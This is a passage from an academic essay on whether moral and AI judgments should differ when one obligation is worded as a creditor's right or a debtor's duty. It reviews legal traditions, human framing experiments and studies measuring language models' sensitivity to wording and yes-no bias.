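All this assumes that the suggestions come from how people use the words and aren't part of what the words mean. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, questions that assumption for the pairs psychologists usually study, such as beef that is "75% lean" or "25% fat". In the debt example, enforceability is probably not part of what "right" means, because "John has a right to the money, though no court would enforce it" doesn't sound like a contradiction. If "right" did mean "enforceable claim", the two sentences about the debt would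 differ in meaning and wouldn't be a matched pair.

### Why rights come out broad and duties narrow

Jonker offers several reasons why rights are described in less detail than duties. Movements that demand protection as a right state it as generally as their ambitions require and leave policymakers to refine it. A bill of rights has to be short and stirring, so it tends to use abstract nouns such as "security", which cover many acts. People also use "right" to mark out a sphere of benefit or of freedom from interference, which they can do without listing everything in it. When people talk about duties, they want to know exactly what somebody has to do.

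Grammar adds to the difference. "John has a right to security" is good English, but "Mary has a duty to security" is not. The speaker has to add a verb, which usually makes the duty more specific. Jonker slightly overstates this, because English has "a duty of care" and "a duty of loyalty". But those nouns name what the duty's bearer must show, and English has no equally easy way, when describing a duty, to name what the right's holder is supposed to enjoy.

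Jonker concludes that this is only a habit of speech, which philosophers should discount. That is good advice for someone testing correlativity, but for an adviser the habit matters because a speaker's choice of words can reveal what they know. Someone who tells the adviser that Mary has a duty to transfer £100 by midnight has probably looked at the terms of the loan, while someone who says that John has a right to his money may not know when it is due. Jonker's account therefore helps to defend correlativity but also gives some support to the objection about leakage.

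### John's question and Mary's

Sometimes the wording shows that people are asking different questions about the same obligation. When John writes, "I have a right to be paid today. What can I do?", he wants to know what he may demand. When Mary writes, "I have a duty to pay John today. What should I do?", she wants to know what she must do.

Jonker reports a similar distinction from Johann Frick, who thinks morality has two "faces". One concerns whether an agent acted permissibly, and the other whether the agent injured someone in a way that damages the relationship between them. Frick's distinction is about judging an act, but people who want advice before acting also ask from different sides of an obligation.

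Good advice differs accordingly, since John can extend the deadline and Mary can only ask him to. Both kinds of advice are consistent with the view that Mary may not pay late without John's agreement. One could check this by asking at the end of both conversations, "If John doesn't agree to wait, may Mary pay next week?" The AI system should give the same answer each time.

Advice to the two people can differ greatly and still be consistent. Suppose a system tells John to let the matter rest for a week and tells Mary to pay today. Each answer is about the conduct of the person asking, even though it seems to side against them. It can be unkind of John to insist on the money even if he is entitled to it.

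Who is asking can also reveal facts about the debt. If John asks how to get his money today, he evidently hasn't agreed to wait, whereas Mary's message doesn't show whether he has. But a system would learn just as much if John had written, "Mary has a duty to pay me today," because the evidence comes from the fact that John is asking, not from the word "right".

### Legal and political vocabularies

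Some legal traditions prefer one vocabulary over the other. Cover (1987) wrote in *Obligation* that every legal culture has its fundamental words. In American law the word is "rights", and in Jewish law it is *mitzvah*. *Mitzvah* literally means "commandment", but Cover thought its general use was closer to "incumbent obligation".

Cover linked rights to the founding story of a social contract between individuals, and obligations to that of the revelation at Mount Sinai, which nobody chose. He thought that mutual obligation helped to hold Jewish communities together through some 1,900 years without a state and with little power to force anyone to comply. *Enjoin Them upon Your Children to Keep* (2022), a chapter on Cover's essay, uses medical care as an example. In the rights tradition, justice means fulfilling an individual's right to affordable care, and in the obligation tradition it means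 that the community meets its obligation to provide that care.

A user who calls repaying a loan a *mitzvah* has revealed something about the rules they live by, but it would be unwise to guess from that word how those rules treat debtors. A legal system built on obligation can still be lenient with someone who doesn't pay. According to Broyde and Weiner, classical Jewish law let a creditor collect from the debtor's property, including land the debtor had since sold, but not imprison an ordinary debtor or put him to work. If he had nothing, he was in effect excused. Common-law countries, where people speak more of rights, used debtors' prisons, which most American states abolished only around 1833.

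The two traditions may also differ less than they seem to. Rosensweig and Mermelstein, in *Rights and Duties in Jewish Law*, argue that rights are central to Jewish law, partly because rights are correlates of duties in Hohfeld's analysis and partly because some commandments are best understood as protecting individuals' rights. The law of debt supports their argument, since an obligation by itself gives the creditor a lien, which is a right over the debtor's property (Jewish Virtual Library, *Law of Obligations*). Cover himself accepted that talk of rights and talk of duties often mix.

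Benjamin Porat goes further, arguing in *Deciding between Contradicting Norms* (2022) that a legal system based on rights resolves conflicts between norms by a different process from one based on duties, even though rights and duties are correlative. In *Jewish Law as a Duty-Based System and Why It Matters* (2024), he adds that the choice of language reflects a choice of values and leads to different legal outcomes. If he is right, a conflict between Mary's debt and another obligation could be resolved differently in the two systems.

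That wouldn't refute the same-answer requirement, which compares two descriptions of a debt under one set of rules. Porat's two systems have different rules for handling conflicts. A user who wants to know what Jewish law requires of Mary can say so with either wording, and the same rules should then apply to both.

In political argument, vocabulary can also determine which obligations people discuss. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in 1988 that thinking about children should start from adults' obligations instead of children's rights. She said that some of our fundamental obligations are owed neither to everyone nor to anyone specified in advance. For example, adults ought to be kind to children and help them develop, but no child can claim or waive this until a family or school connects particular adults with particular children. A discussion that begins with children's rights is likely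 to leave out such obligations.

O'Neill also doubted that the language of rights helps children much politically. Oppressed adults can use it to press their own claims, but a young child depends on the people she would have to make claims against, and her main remedy is to grow up.

O'Neill's argument is more convincing about kindness than about schooling. A child who grows up unable to read seems to have been denied something she could claim, even if somebody else has to claim it for her. But if O'Neill is right about kindness, a system could consistently say that adults have a duty to be kind to children and that no particular child has a right to that kindness. On her view, the duty isn't yet owed to anyone in particular, so the two descriptions aren't equivalent.

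A contract's wording may help settle who can sue. Suppose an office hires a cleaning firm under a contract that reads, "The firm has a duty to pay its cleaners at least £13 an hour." The clause doesn't specify whether the firm owes this to the office or to the cleaners, and a court might decide that only the office can enforce it. The cleaners would have a much better case if the clause read, "Each cleaner has a right that the firm pay her at least £13 an hour." Vishkin and Ginges also recommend writing workers' entitlements as rights, but their reason concerns how people judge unequal arrangements.

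"The firm owes each cleaner a duty to pay her at least £13 an hour" should in principle work just as well, because it also names the person with the claim. Drafters may still find "right" more convenient. In the Scottish succession statute, for example, a clause about duties would have had to describe an executor who had not yet been appointed. A court has good reason to ask why a drafter chose one word over the other, because drafters choose their words carefully and expect others to rely on them. People usually take less care when they type a question to a chatbot.

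### Stating the facts in both versions

If a word suggests facts the story doesn't mention, the obvious fix is to state them. For the debt, that means adding the same few sentences to the version about John's right and the version about Mary's duty.

| What the wording may suggest | Sentence to add to both versions | Could it affect whether Mary may delay? |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is enforceable | John could recover the money in court. | Hardly, because Mary owes it either way |
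| The holder may waive it | John could agree to wait, but he has not. | Yes, since his agreement would permit the delay |
| It outweighs other considerations | A serious enough need could justify paying late. | Yes, directly |
| The speaker has left out details | Mary must pay the full £100 by midnight. | Yes, since a vague deadline leaves more room |
| The duty varies with the bearer's means | Mary has the money, and what she owes does not depend on her income. | Yes, if the listener would otherwise think she was poor |

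Once a listener knows a fact, the speaker's choice of word gives no further evidence of it. Someone who already knows that only one firm in the contract needed flexibility learns nothing more about that need when the clause uses the word "right". So if a system's verdicts on the two wordings differed before the facts were stated and agree afterwards, the earlier difference probably came from inference. If they still differ, the system is probably reacting to the word itself, which is a framing effect.

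Agreement isn't conclusive, because the added sentences might settle the case so firmly that no wording could matter. If the story said that John had agreed to wait, even a system sensitive to the word "right" would allow the delay under both descriptions, if it was reasonable. It helps to keep the sister's need close to the point at which the system's answer changes, and to add the sentences one at a time. If the difference disappears only when the story says that a serious need could justify paying late, the system had probably been treating John's right as a trump.

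Any remaining difference between the answers could come from a suggestion that isn't in the table. Anyone who defends the system on that ground should be able to name the suggestion, and a sentence about it can then be added to both versions. If nobody can name one, the defence is hard to take seriously.

The system isn't fully excused if its answers differ because of an inference, either. If it assumed from the word "right" that John and Mary had a written contract, it was guessing, and Mary can't correct the guess unless the system tells her about it. It would do better to say, "If you agreed a firm date, you should pay today unless John lets you wait." That answer works for both wordings and doesn't rely on a guess.

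### When the facts run out

The remedy works well for a debt because the relevant facts are few and easy to state, but it is harder to apply to gratitude. Suppose Ben drove Ann's father to hospital every week for a year and wouldn't take any money. Now Ben is moving house and asks Ann to help all day on Saturday, when she had hoped to rest. May she say no?

Jonker discusses duties of this kind. Ann clearly owes Ben gratitude, but she has to work out from the context what that requires. Following his treatment, the matched pair would be "Ben has a right that Ann do whatever appropriately expresses her gratitude" and "Ann owes Ben a duty to do whatever appropriately expresses her gratitude."

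The first sentence suggests that Ben can call in the favour, and perhaps that he drove Ann's father on that understanding. The second leaves more to Ann's judgment. Both versions could say openly that Ben expected nothing in return and has other friends who can carry boxes. But they would still leave out a good deal, such as how he asked, what the two of them usually do for each other, and how tired Ann really is. And nobody can add the most important fact, whether gratitude requires her to help on Saturday, without answering the question.

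So if a system gives different answers here, adding facts won't show whether it inferred something from the word or reacted to the word itself. Another way to stop the wording from conveying information is to tell the system that a coin toss decided which sentence it would see. P("right" | F) and P("right" | not F) in Bayes' rule are then both 1/2 for every fact F, including facts that nobody has thought of. Their ratio is 1, so a system that believes the coin toss happened has no good reason to infer anything from the word.

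People don't reliably reason this way. Ghasemi and colleagues also made the speaker seem less free to choose the wording, but this weakened the framing effect only occasionally, mainly when the same participants saw both versions. A system, too, might keep reacting to "right" out of habit after hearing about the coin. The habit may have come from sensible inferences in other conversations, but the reaction would be a mistake here.

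The coin example doesn't address doubts about whether the sentences are true. Many people would deny that Ben has a right to Ann's gratitude, and a system that agreed with them might set aside the sentence about his right while accepting the one about her duty. It would then be disputing that a duty of gratitude implies a matching right, a position some philosophers could defend, so conflicting verdicts about Ann are weaker evidence of a mistake than conflicting verdicts about Mary. A system can still avoid the conflict without settling that dispute or knowing every detail. It could say under both wordings that Ann should normally help a friend who has done so much for her, but may refuse if she is worn out and Ben can manage without her.

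## How people judge the two wordings

Only a few experiments address whether people treat a right and its matching duty alike. The most direct are by Vishkin and Ginges, who also ran the study about the supplier and the distributor. They found that Americans rated an arrangement as slightly less fair when it was described in terms of rights than in terms of responsibilities. Vishkin and Ginges use "responsibility", "duty" and "obligation" interchangeably, but acknowledge that the differences may matter.

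### Reciprocal chores

Restating a duty as a right usually changes the grammatical subject, as when "Children have a responsibility to respect their parents" becomes "Parents have a right to be respected by their children". Earlier research found that changing the subject alone can change how people judge a person, so people might react differently to the second sentence because of its subject, not the word "right".

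Vishkin and Ginges avoided this problem by giving each party a chore. In the rights version of their first study, a married couple called Bill and Sophie divide the dinner chores. Sophie has the right to have Bill cook her food, and Bill has the right to have Sophie clean his dirty dishes. In the responsibilities version, which is about another couple, one spouse has the responsibility to cook for the other, and the other has the responsibility to clean the cook's dishes. Both versions have the same chores and make each spouse the subject of one clause. The method only works for people of similar standing. Many people would find it more natural to say that parents have a right to their children's respect than that children have a right to their parents' respect.

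Every participant read both versions and rated each arrangement from 1 to 5 on how equal, unfair, immoral and respectful of both sides it was. The researchers reversed the scores for "unfair" and "immoral" and averaged all four, so a higher average means participants judged the arrangement fairer. They also varied which version came first, which names went with which version, and whether the man or the woman cooked.

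| Arrangement | Participants | Rights | Responsibilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses divide cooking and dishes | 204 | 4.28 | 4.41 | 0.13 |
| Spouses divide housework and earning an income | 180 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 0.10 |
| New flatmates divide cooking and dishes | 232 | 4.01 | 4.16 | 0.15 |

The effect is reliable. It went the same way all three times, and chance would rarely produce differences like these. It didn't depend on which spouse had which chore. The researchers also preregistered the flatmate study, recording their plan before they collected the data. They ran it because talk of rights may sound odd between spouses, and people might rate an arrangement lower for that reason. Rights should sound less odd between the flatmates, who were strangers until recently, but the difference was no smaller.

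The effect is also small. Changing one of the four ratings by one point moves a person's average by 0.25, so a difference of 0.13 would result if about half the participants rated the rights version one point lower on one rating and everyone else answered identically. All the averages were above the midpoint of 3, so people tended to find the arrangements fair under both wordings. What the spouses were dividing seems to have mattered at least five times as much as the wording, since ratings for housework and income were almost 0.7 points below those for cooking and dishes.

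With differences this small, even small mismatches between the versions could matter. Vishkin and Ginges say that both versions have the same parties and content, which is nearly true of the dinner chores. But a right to have "her food" cooked might suggest every meal, while a responsibility to "cook food" for someone sounds less demanding. In the housework study, one spouse has "the responsibility to take care of the household chores", with no mention of whom it is owed to. That responsibility could be just a job rather than a duty owed to someone.

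### Choosing a clause for a contract

In the study about the supplier and the distributor, each participant considered one contract and said which wording of the clause would be fairer. Vishkin and Ginges also ran a version in which 293 people each considered both contracts.

| Study | Who needs flexibility | Rights clause fairer | Responsibilities clause fairer | Equally fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
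| Same people, both contracts | One firm | 19.1% | 50.2% | 30.7% |
| Same people, both contracts | Both firms | 6.1% | 53.6% | 40.3% |
| Separate groups | One firm | 12.2% | 43.4% | 44.4% |
| Separate groups | Both firms | 7.0% | 65.0% | 28.0% |

More people chose the rights clause when only one firm needed flexibility. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that wording a one-sided arrangement as a right makes the inequality easier to see, which protects the disadvantaged firm. The increase was 13 percentage points when people considered both contracts, but only about 5 when they considered one. The share who called the clauses equally fair rose in one study and fell in the other, so it is hard to conclude much from it.

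These participants saw the two clauses side by side, and only 28% to 44% called them equally fair. This does not necessarily mean that people see the two descriptions as different even after noticing the connection, because the question was about what to write in a contract. Someone might prefer the responsibilities clause because it states directly what the supplier must do, without thinking that the supplier would owe any less under the other clause.

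### Did the participants make a mistake?

Vishkin and Ginges suggest that people see responsibilities as depending on context, including what each person can do and how the people involved are related, but see rights as belonging to individuals whatever their circumstances. People may therefore see an unequal division of responsibilities as a sensible response to the situation, but an unequal division of rights as unequal treatment. They acknowledge that their studies are "silent regarding the precise reason" for the difference.

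If they are right, the participants may have inferred something from the wording, as a reader of the contract could. Someone who reads about responsibilities might assume, for instance, that the spouse who cooks gets home earlier. But the chore stories specify who does what, which leaves less to infer.

Participants may also have assumed that the couple used these words themselves. Spouses who negotiate dinner in terms of rights could seem less respectful of each other, and respect was one of the four things participants rated. Participants who gave lower ratings for that reason would be judging how the couple treat each other, not making a mistake about the chores. The published averages combine the four ratings, so they don't show whether people thought the rights version was less respectful, less equal or both.

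Many participants may have just reacted to the word "right" and would have changed their ratings if someone had pointed out that the arrangements were the same. The researchers didn't ask them to reconsider, and they didn't include in both versions the facts that each wording might suggest.

Psychologists once grouped framing with priming, the supposed power of incidental details such as a dirty desk to change people's moral judgments, because both seemed to show that judgments are unstable. Knobe (2025) points out in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* that the priming results in social psychology have largely failed to replicate, while framing effects have held up well. He therefore suggests that framing reveals stable intuitions that contradict each other. In the disease problem, he feels that the sure option is correct under one wording, that the gamble is correct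 under the other, and that the correct answer can't differ between them. He has all three intuitions at once, much as a visual illusion persists after you know it is one.

Someone might similarly feel that rights should be equal, that people may divide responsibilities according to circumstances, and that the two chore stories describe the same arrangement. They would have to give up at least one of these intuitions, but asking them again wouldn't reveal which.

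The experiments don't show whether participants erred or whether the wording would change a verdict. Participants rated how fair an arrangement was, but nobody asked them to decide whether Bill may skip the cooking tonight. A participant could rate the rights version as slightly less fair and still say under both wordings that he may not skip it.

### Whom rights and duties seem to benefit

People's associations with the two words may explain part of the difference. In *Reasoning about rights and duties*, Hilton, Charalambides and Hoareau gave 234 French students a set of public rules and asked them to complete each with "the right" or "the duty". The students mostly agreed with one another. For example, at least 90% said that workers who lose their jobs have a right to claim unemployment benefit, and all said that train passengers have a duty to punch their tickets.

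Some of the students also judged who benefited most from each rule. On a scale from 0 (the individual) to 1 (the group or organisation), rights averaged 0.19 and duties 0.61. So the students thought rights mainly benefited individuals, while duties benefited both sides, the group somewhat more. If people carry this association over to private arrangements, "responsibility" may make cooking sound like a contribution to the household, and "right" like a benefit for one person.

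However, these rights and duties aren't matched pairs. One is an unemployed person's right to a benefit, and the other is a passenger's duty concerning a ticket. The duty that matches the right to unemployment benefit is the state's duty to pay it, and the students would probably have said that this duty also benefits the unemployed person. The gap between 0.19 and 0.61 therefore reflects a difference between rules, not between two descriptions of one rule.

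Hilton and colleagues came across a matching duty by accident in a later experiment. One of their rules was that people on very low incomes "must receive" income support. They realised that readers might take this as an instruction to social security clerks, which would turn the claimants' right into the officials' duty. In the next experiment they replaced "receive" with "claim" to exclude that reading, although it would have been useful for studying matched pairs.

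These later experiments, with 417 students in total, tested how far people follow the literal meaning of a rule. The researchers combined familiar rights and duties with "may", "must", "must not" and "need not", even where the result was absurd, and asked what would count as breaking the rule. Taken literally, "Users of public transport may hold a transport pass" doesn't require anyone to have one. But when "may" appeared in a familiar duty like this, 56% of students said that failing to perform the duty would break the rule. When "must" appeared in a familiar right, only 63% said that going without the benefit would break the rule, compared with 100% for neglecting a duty.

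In the final experiment, the rules used expressions such as "have the right" and "have the duty" instead. Students read, for instance, that drivers "have the right" to hold a licence. For rules of this kind, 48% still thought going without the document was a violation. In 18 comparisons across the three experiments, the literal meaning gave no reason to expect a difference between familiar rights and duties. All 18 showed a difference in the direction the researchers predicted, and 12 of these differences were statistically significant.

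The wording still had large effects, but the students often relied on what they knew about trains and driving licences when the sentence contradicted it. People may do the same with debts, since most know how a loan works whether they hear about the lender's right or the borrower's duty. If so, the choice of word would probably matter more in unfamiliar arrangements. These experiments can't confirm that, because a "right" to hold a licence is a liberty, not a claim-right.

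### Asking what is obligatory or impermissible

The wording of a question can also influence the answer, even if the story stays the same. Koralus and Alfano (2016), in *Reasons-based moral judgment and the erotetic theory*, tested this with a dilemma about Jane, who is hiding from soldiers with her crying baby and some townspeople. She can keep her hand over the baby's mouth and smother it, or remove her hand, and the soldiers will find and kill the townspeople. Those are her only options, so one is obligatory if and only if the other is impermissible.

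Some of the 812 participants had to say which option was morally obligatory, and the others had to say which was morally impermissible. Each option came with a short list of considerations. About 74% said Jane was obligated to keep her hand in place, but only 53% said it was impermissible to remove it. A second experiment moved the emotive language from one option to the other, and the figures were 70% and 57%.

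A third experiment, which used six dilemmas, suggests that the lists caused the effect. In one dilemma, a governor must either pardon an 18-year-old or leave her to serve thirty years for a crime that deserves five.

| Pardon dilemma | Pardoning is obligatory | Refusing is impermissible |
|---|---|---|
| With lists of considerations | 75.4% | 56.3% |
| Without lists | 71.3% | 74.8% |

Four of the six dilemmas produced a statistically significant gap between the questions with the lists, and none did without them. Koralus and Alfano think people treat a consideration as a possible answer to whatever question they face. "It would save the townspeople" directly answers "What is obligatory?" It bears on "What is impermissible?" only if the person also infers that an obligation to do one thing rules out the other, which many people apparently don't do.

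This looks more like a mistake than the difference in fairness ratings does. The participants had the same facts, and it is hard to see how they could have learned anything about Jane from the researchers' choice of question. Some caution is still sensible, because Koralus and Alfano modelled their study on experiments by the psychologist Eldar Shafir, which other researchers have had mixed success in repeating. Koralus and Alfano also varied only the question, so their study doesn't show that describing an obligation as a right or as a duty has a similar effect.

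Other changes in wording matter less, or change the question's meaning. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, people judged 15 stories using one of four adjectives. They were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy", but the differences were small. Someone can consistently call an act wrong but not blameworthy, since the person who did it may have had a good excuse. In *It's not right but it's permitted*, 660 people judged three dilemmas under seven different terms. The judgment in that title is also consistent.

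### Other countries and legal traditions

All of Vishkin and Ginges's participants were in the United States, and there seems to be no published replication of their studies, there or elsewhere. Vishkin and Ginges suggest two ways the results might depend on culture. Talk of rights might make inequality seem more unfair only where people openly endorse equality. Alternatively, using a culture's usual moral vocabulary, whether of rights or responsibilities, might strengthen whatever values its members endorse. These explanations could be tested in a country where people value equality but speak mostly of duties. The American pattern should appear there if the first is correct, and should probably reverse if the second is.

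Some evidence suggests that mentioning rights affects people differently in different countries. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2021) gave nationally representative samples in Canada and Israel a decision task that drew attention to rights. In Canada, this seemed to reduce the influence of people's political motivations on their decisions, whereas in Israel its effect depended on their political preferences. The task didn't compare rights with duties, so it offers only indirect evidence that responses to the two wordings would differ across cultures.

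Porat's argument about rights-based and duty-based law in *Deciding between Contradicting Norms* rests on Western and Jewish legal sources, and he doesn't appear to have tested it in experiments. We still don't know whether ordinary people or judges would resolve a conflict between two obligations differently if they read about duties instead of rights.

### Human answers as a standard

Researchers often test a model's moral judgments by comparing them with people's answers. For matched pairs, this method could reward inconsistency. If a model has to predict the average fairness ratings in the flatmate study, it scores best by giving 4.01 to the rights version and 4.16 to the responsibilities version. A model that treats the arrangements alike and gives both versions 4.085 misses each average by 0.075, so it scores worse.

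An error of 0.075 hardly matters, but the gaps in Koralus and Alfano's experiments were much larger. A model would reproduce those gaps if it learned to copy the percentage of people choosing each option, but not if it always gave the majority's answer, because the majority favoured the same option under both questions in every dilemma they tested. In the disease problem, however, the majority switched options with the wording, so following the majority would make a model contradict itself.

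Collecting more answers wouldn't solve the problem. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample, but a systematic difference between wordings becomes easier to measure. Asking people in more countries could show how widespread the difference is, but not which answer is better. If people gave one verdict about John's right and another about Mary's duty, a model could match both only by breaking the requirement to give the same answer to both wordings.

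Human judgment alone therefore can't be the standard for matched pairs, but it is still useful evidence about many of the verdicts. If nearly everyone said, under both wordings, that Mary may not pay John late just to buy her sister new shoes, a system would need a very good reason to answer differently.

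## How language models respond to equivalent moral descriptions

No published experiment seems to have described the same obligation to language models as a right and as a duty and compared their verdicts, so the evidence is indirect. Some studies vary how a dilemma is told or how the question is asked, while others test whether models can infer one description of an obligation or a fact from another.

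The closest to a direct test is in *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), which translates a model's answers into logical notation and checks them for contradictions. In one scenario, the first answer treats respecting someone's right to the truth as an unconditional obligation, while the second treats the obligation to the truth as only possible and dependent on other conditions. The paper classes these answers as contradictory, on the assumption that the right and the obligation are the same moral duty. A test using matched descriptions would need to establish that equivalence beforehand. These answers also differ in their conditions, so the contradiction can't be attributed to the words "right" and "obligation".

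*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) concludes that models can't be relied on to handle conflicts over human rights consistently across languages, answer formats and framings. This is a reason to suspect that models also answer differently when an obligation is described as a right rather than a duty, but it doesn't show that they do.

### One dispute told in different ways

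The largest study of retold dilemmas is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* by van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026). They collected 2,939 posts about personal conflicts from the Reddit forum that Klem and Peters also used, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in eleven ways without changing the underlying conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict. Four other models then assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, producing 129,156 judgments of the rewritten posts.

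Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one. Persuasion cues added remarks such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". The point-of-view versions retold the story without the forum's jargon, in the first person or in the third person, which called the narrator "the main person".

To interpret the results, we need to know how often a system changes its verdict when asked the identical question again (the repeat baseline).

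| Model | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view | Three identical runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits change verdicts no more often than repetition does. This probably slightly understates the effect of the edits, because three runs are more likely to disagree by chance than a single verdict on an edited post is to differ from the original. With two possible verdicts, a single new run would differ from the majority of three only a third to two-thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. The comparable baseline is therefore around 3% to 6%, and surface edits seem to change a few verdicts that repetition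 would not.

A change in point of view is the edit most similar to a switch from right to duty. Restating John's right as Mary's duty describes the same obligation from her side, much as retelling a quarrel from outside describes the same events from a different position. Surface edits don't involve the parties' positions, and persuasion cues add information that a model might reasonably respond to.

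Still, 24.3% is probably a poor estimate of how many verdicts would change if a right were redescribed as a duty. People who post on the forum already write in the first person, so the first-person version barely changed the point of view, yet it changed 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person version changed 27.3%. Much of the effect may therefore come from dropping the forum's jargon, or from the different instructions that went with each version. The forum's style may act as a cue to its usual verdict, which clears the narrator. That would be information leakage of the kind Sher and McKenzie describe. The six-point gap between the two versions is perhaps a better guide to the effect of perspective alone, and a matched pair changes far less text than either version does.

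Across all eleven rewrites, 12.4% of verdicts changed, but only 58% of those changes altered whether the narrator was at fault. The rest were changes such as from "the narrator" to "everyone", which still blames the narrator. The rewrites therefore changed whether the narrator was at fault in about 7% of judgments (0.58 × 12.4%).

Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, changing 8.9% of the time, while verdicts that blamed everyone or no one changed about half the time. If judgments about debts follow the same pattern, rewording should not change how a model judges Mary when she delays payment to buy shoes, but it may when she delays payment to prevent an eviction.

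The procedure mattered about as much as the point of view. When a model had to explain itself before giving its verdict, 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts changed. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Four models that reason at length before answering (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) also changed 19.4% of their verdicts between procedures. Stronger models have since appeared.

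### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, made a smaller change to the wording. In one of their 14 dilemmas, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. They gave models either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" and required them to answer "agree" or "disagree". The two statements take opposite sides, so they aren't equivalent descriptions, but whether a model endorses the robbery shouldn't depend on which one it is given.

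They tested 16 models, with 30 answers per model to each version of each dilemma:

- eight American commercial models: three from OpenAI (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini), the Haiku and Sonnet versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and xAI's Grok 4.1 with and without reasoning
- four Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-8B
- four small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Granite 3.3 and Phi-4-mini

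If a model must always agree or disagree, and treats each act as either right or wrong, its "agree" rates for the two sentences should add up to 100%. The following figures from their results are averages over all the dilemmas.

| Group | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| American commercial | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Chinese | 37% | 79% | 116% |
| Small open-weight | 24% | 23% | 47% |

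Elkins and Chun count disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the act, so they report that the small models' endorsement jumped from 24% to 77% when the wording changed from "should" to "should not". But in their table, the small models answered "disagree" about three-quarters of the time whichever sentence they saw. The jump therefore seems to result from the scoring, and the answers are little evidence of the models' opinion of robbery.

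Someone who thinks the act is permissible but not required can also consistently reject both sentences. That position doesn't seem to explain the results, because two annotators coded 198 of the answers, including the models' stated reasons, and found only one that took it.

The coding also showed that "agree" and "disagree" are crude measures. Of 102 answers counted as endorsing the act, 39 didn't really endorse it, including 25 that opposed it. In 13% of all coded answers, the reasons contradicted the decision, perhaps partly because the format required the decision first. Based on the human codes, an estimated 34% of answers supported the act under "should" and 26% under "should not". Wording still seems to matter on this measure, but much less than the raw answers suggest.

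In the one direct comparison, Grok 4.1's answers depended less on wording when it used reasoning. Elkins and Chun found that the largest change in its endorsement across four framings was 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it, though two of the framings altered more than the word "not". Turning off the randomness in the models' answers didn't make them more stable across wordings. A model can answer each wording the same way every time and still give opposite answers to two different wordings.

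### Separating the answer from the judgment

Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that models often give the same answer to "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", far more than people do. A model might answer "yes" because of the verdict it expresses, the word itself or where the option is printed, so this pattern doesn't establish that the model's moral judgment changed with the question.

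Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them. The study used 20 moral dilemmas, each with one option that breaks a moral rule for the greater good and another that keeps to the rule. Ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models answered, in 23 configurations that differed mainly in how much reasoning the models could do, for a total of 1.35 million trials. The design has four parts:

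1. **Reverse the question.** Let p₊ be how often a model chooses the greater-good option when "yes" expresses that choice, and p₋ how often it does so when "no" expresses it. The difference b = p₊ − p₋ measures the pull of the answer. The sum z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 cancels the pull and estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against the option) to +1 (always for it).
2. **Reverse the printed order.** Half the questions print "yes" first and half print "no" first. Averaging b over the two orders gives the pull of the word. Half the difference between the orders gives the pull of the position.
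3. **Replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.** "A" can stand for approval in one question and disapproval in the next, while the question and the order also vary. If a model still favours the affirmative verdict when all of these are balanced, the preference can't come from the label or its position.
4. **Measure the stance without a forced choice.** The model rates each option on a numerical scale, in 24 differently worded versions. Separately, it states its decision in its own words and another model records what it decided.

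Suppose a model answers "no" to every question. It never chooses the greater-good option when "yes" expresses that choice and always chooses it when "no" does, so p₊ = 0, p₋ = 1, b = −1 and z = 0. The first part of the design therefore identifies a strong pull toward "no" and no detectable stance on the option. Someone who asked only "Do you approve?" would have concluded that the model firmly opposed it.

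The largest biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, b was −0.91 when "yes" came first, though Huang notes that the data for this configuration are incomplete. A bias towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of b, and a bias towards whichever answer came last accounted for −0.21. These figures imply that b was −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49 when "no" came first. With neutral labels, there was no clear preference for either verdict.

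Several newer models had the opposite problem. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the ordinary test, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, tending to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. The preference persisted when Huang used other labels. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a smaller preference of the same kind. Yes-no bias is therefore not always a matter of words and order, although the largest cases seem to be.

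More reasoning reduced some of these biases but didn't reliably remove them. GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for affirmative verdicts fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as its reasoning effort increased, while its score on the ordinary test hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small biases of every kind. But Huang found that biases vanish where a model has a firm view and are largest where it is nearly undecided. Opus 5 had such firm views on these dilemmas that the test couldn't show how it would respond to a closer case.

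The models seemed to have fairly stable underlying views. Ratings varied much less between differently worded scales than yes-no answers did between questions. In the free-text test, 97.5% of 23,035 responses chose one of the options, and the decisions agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87).

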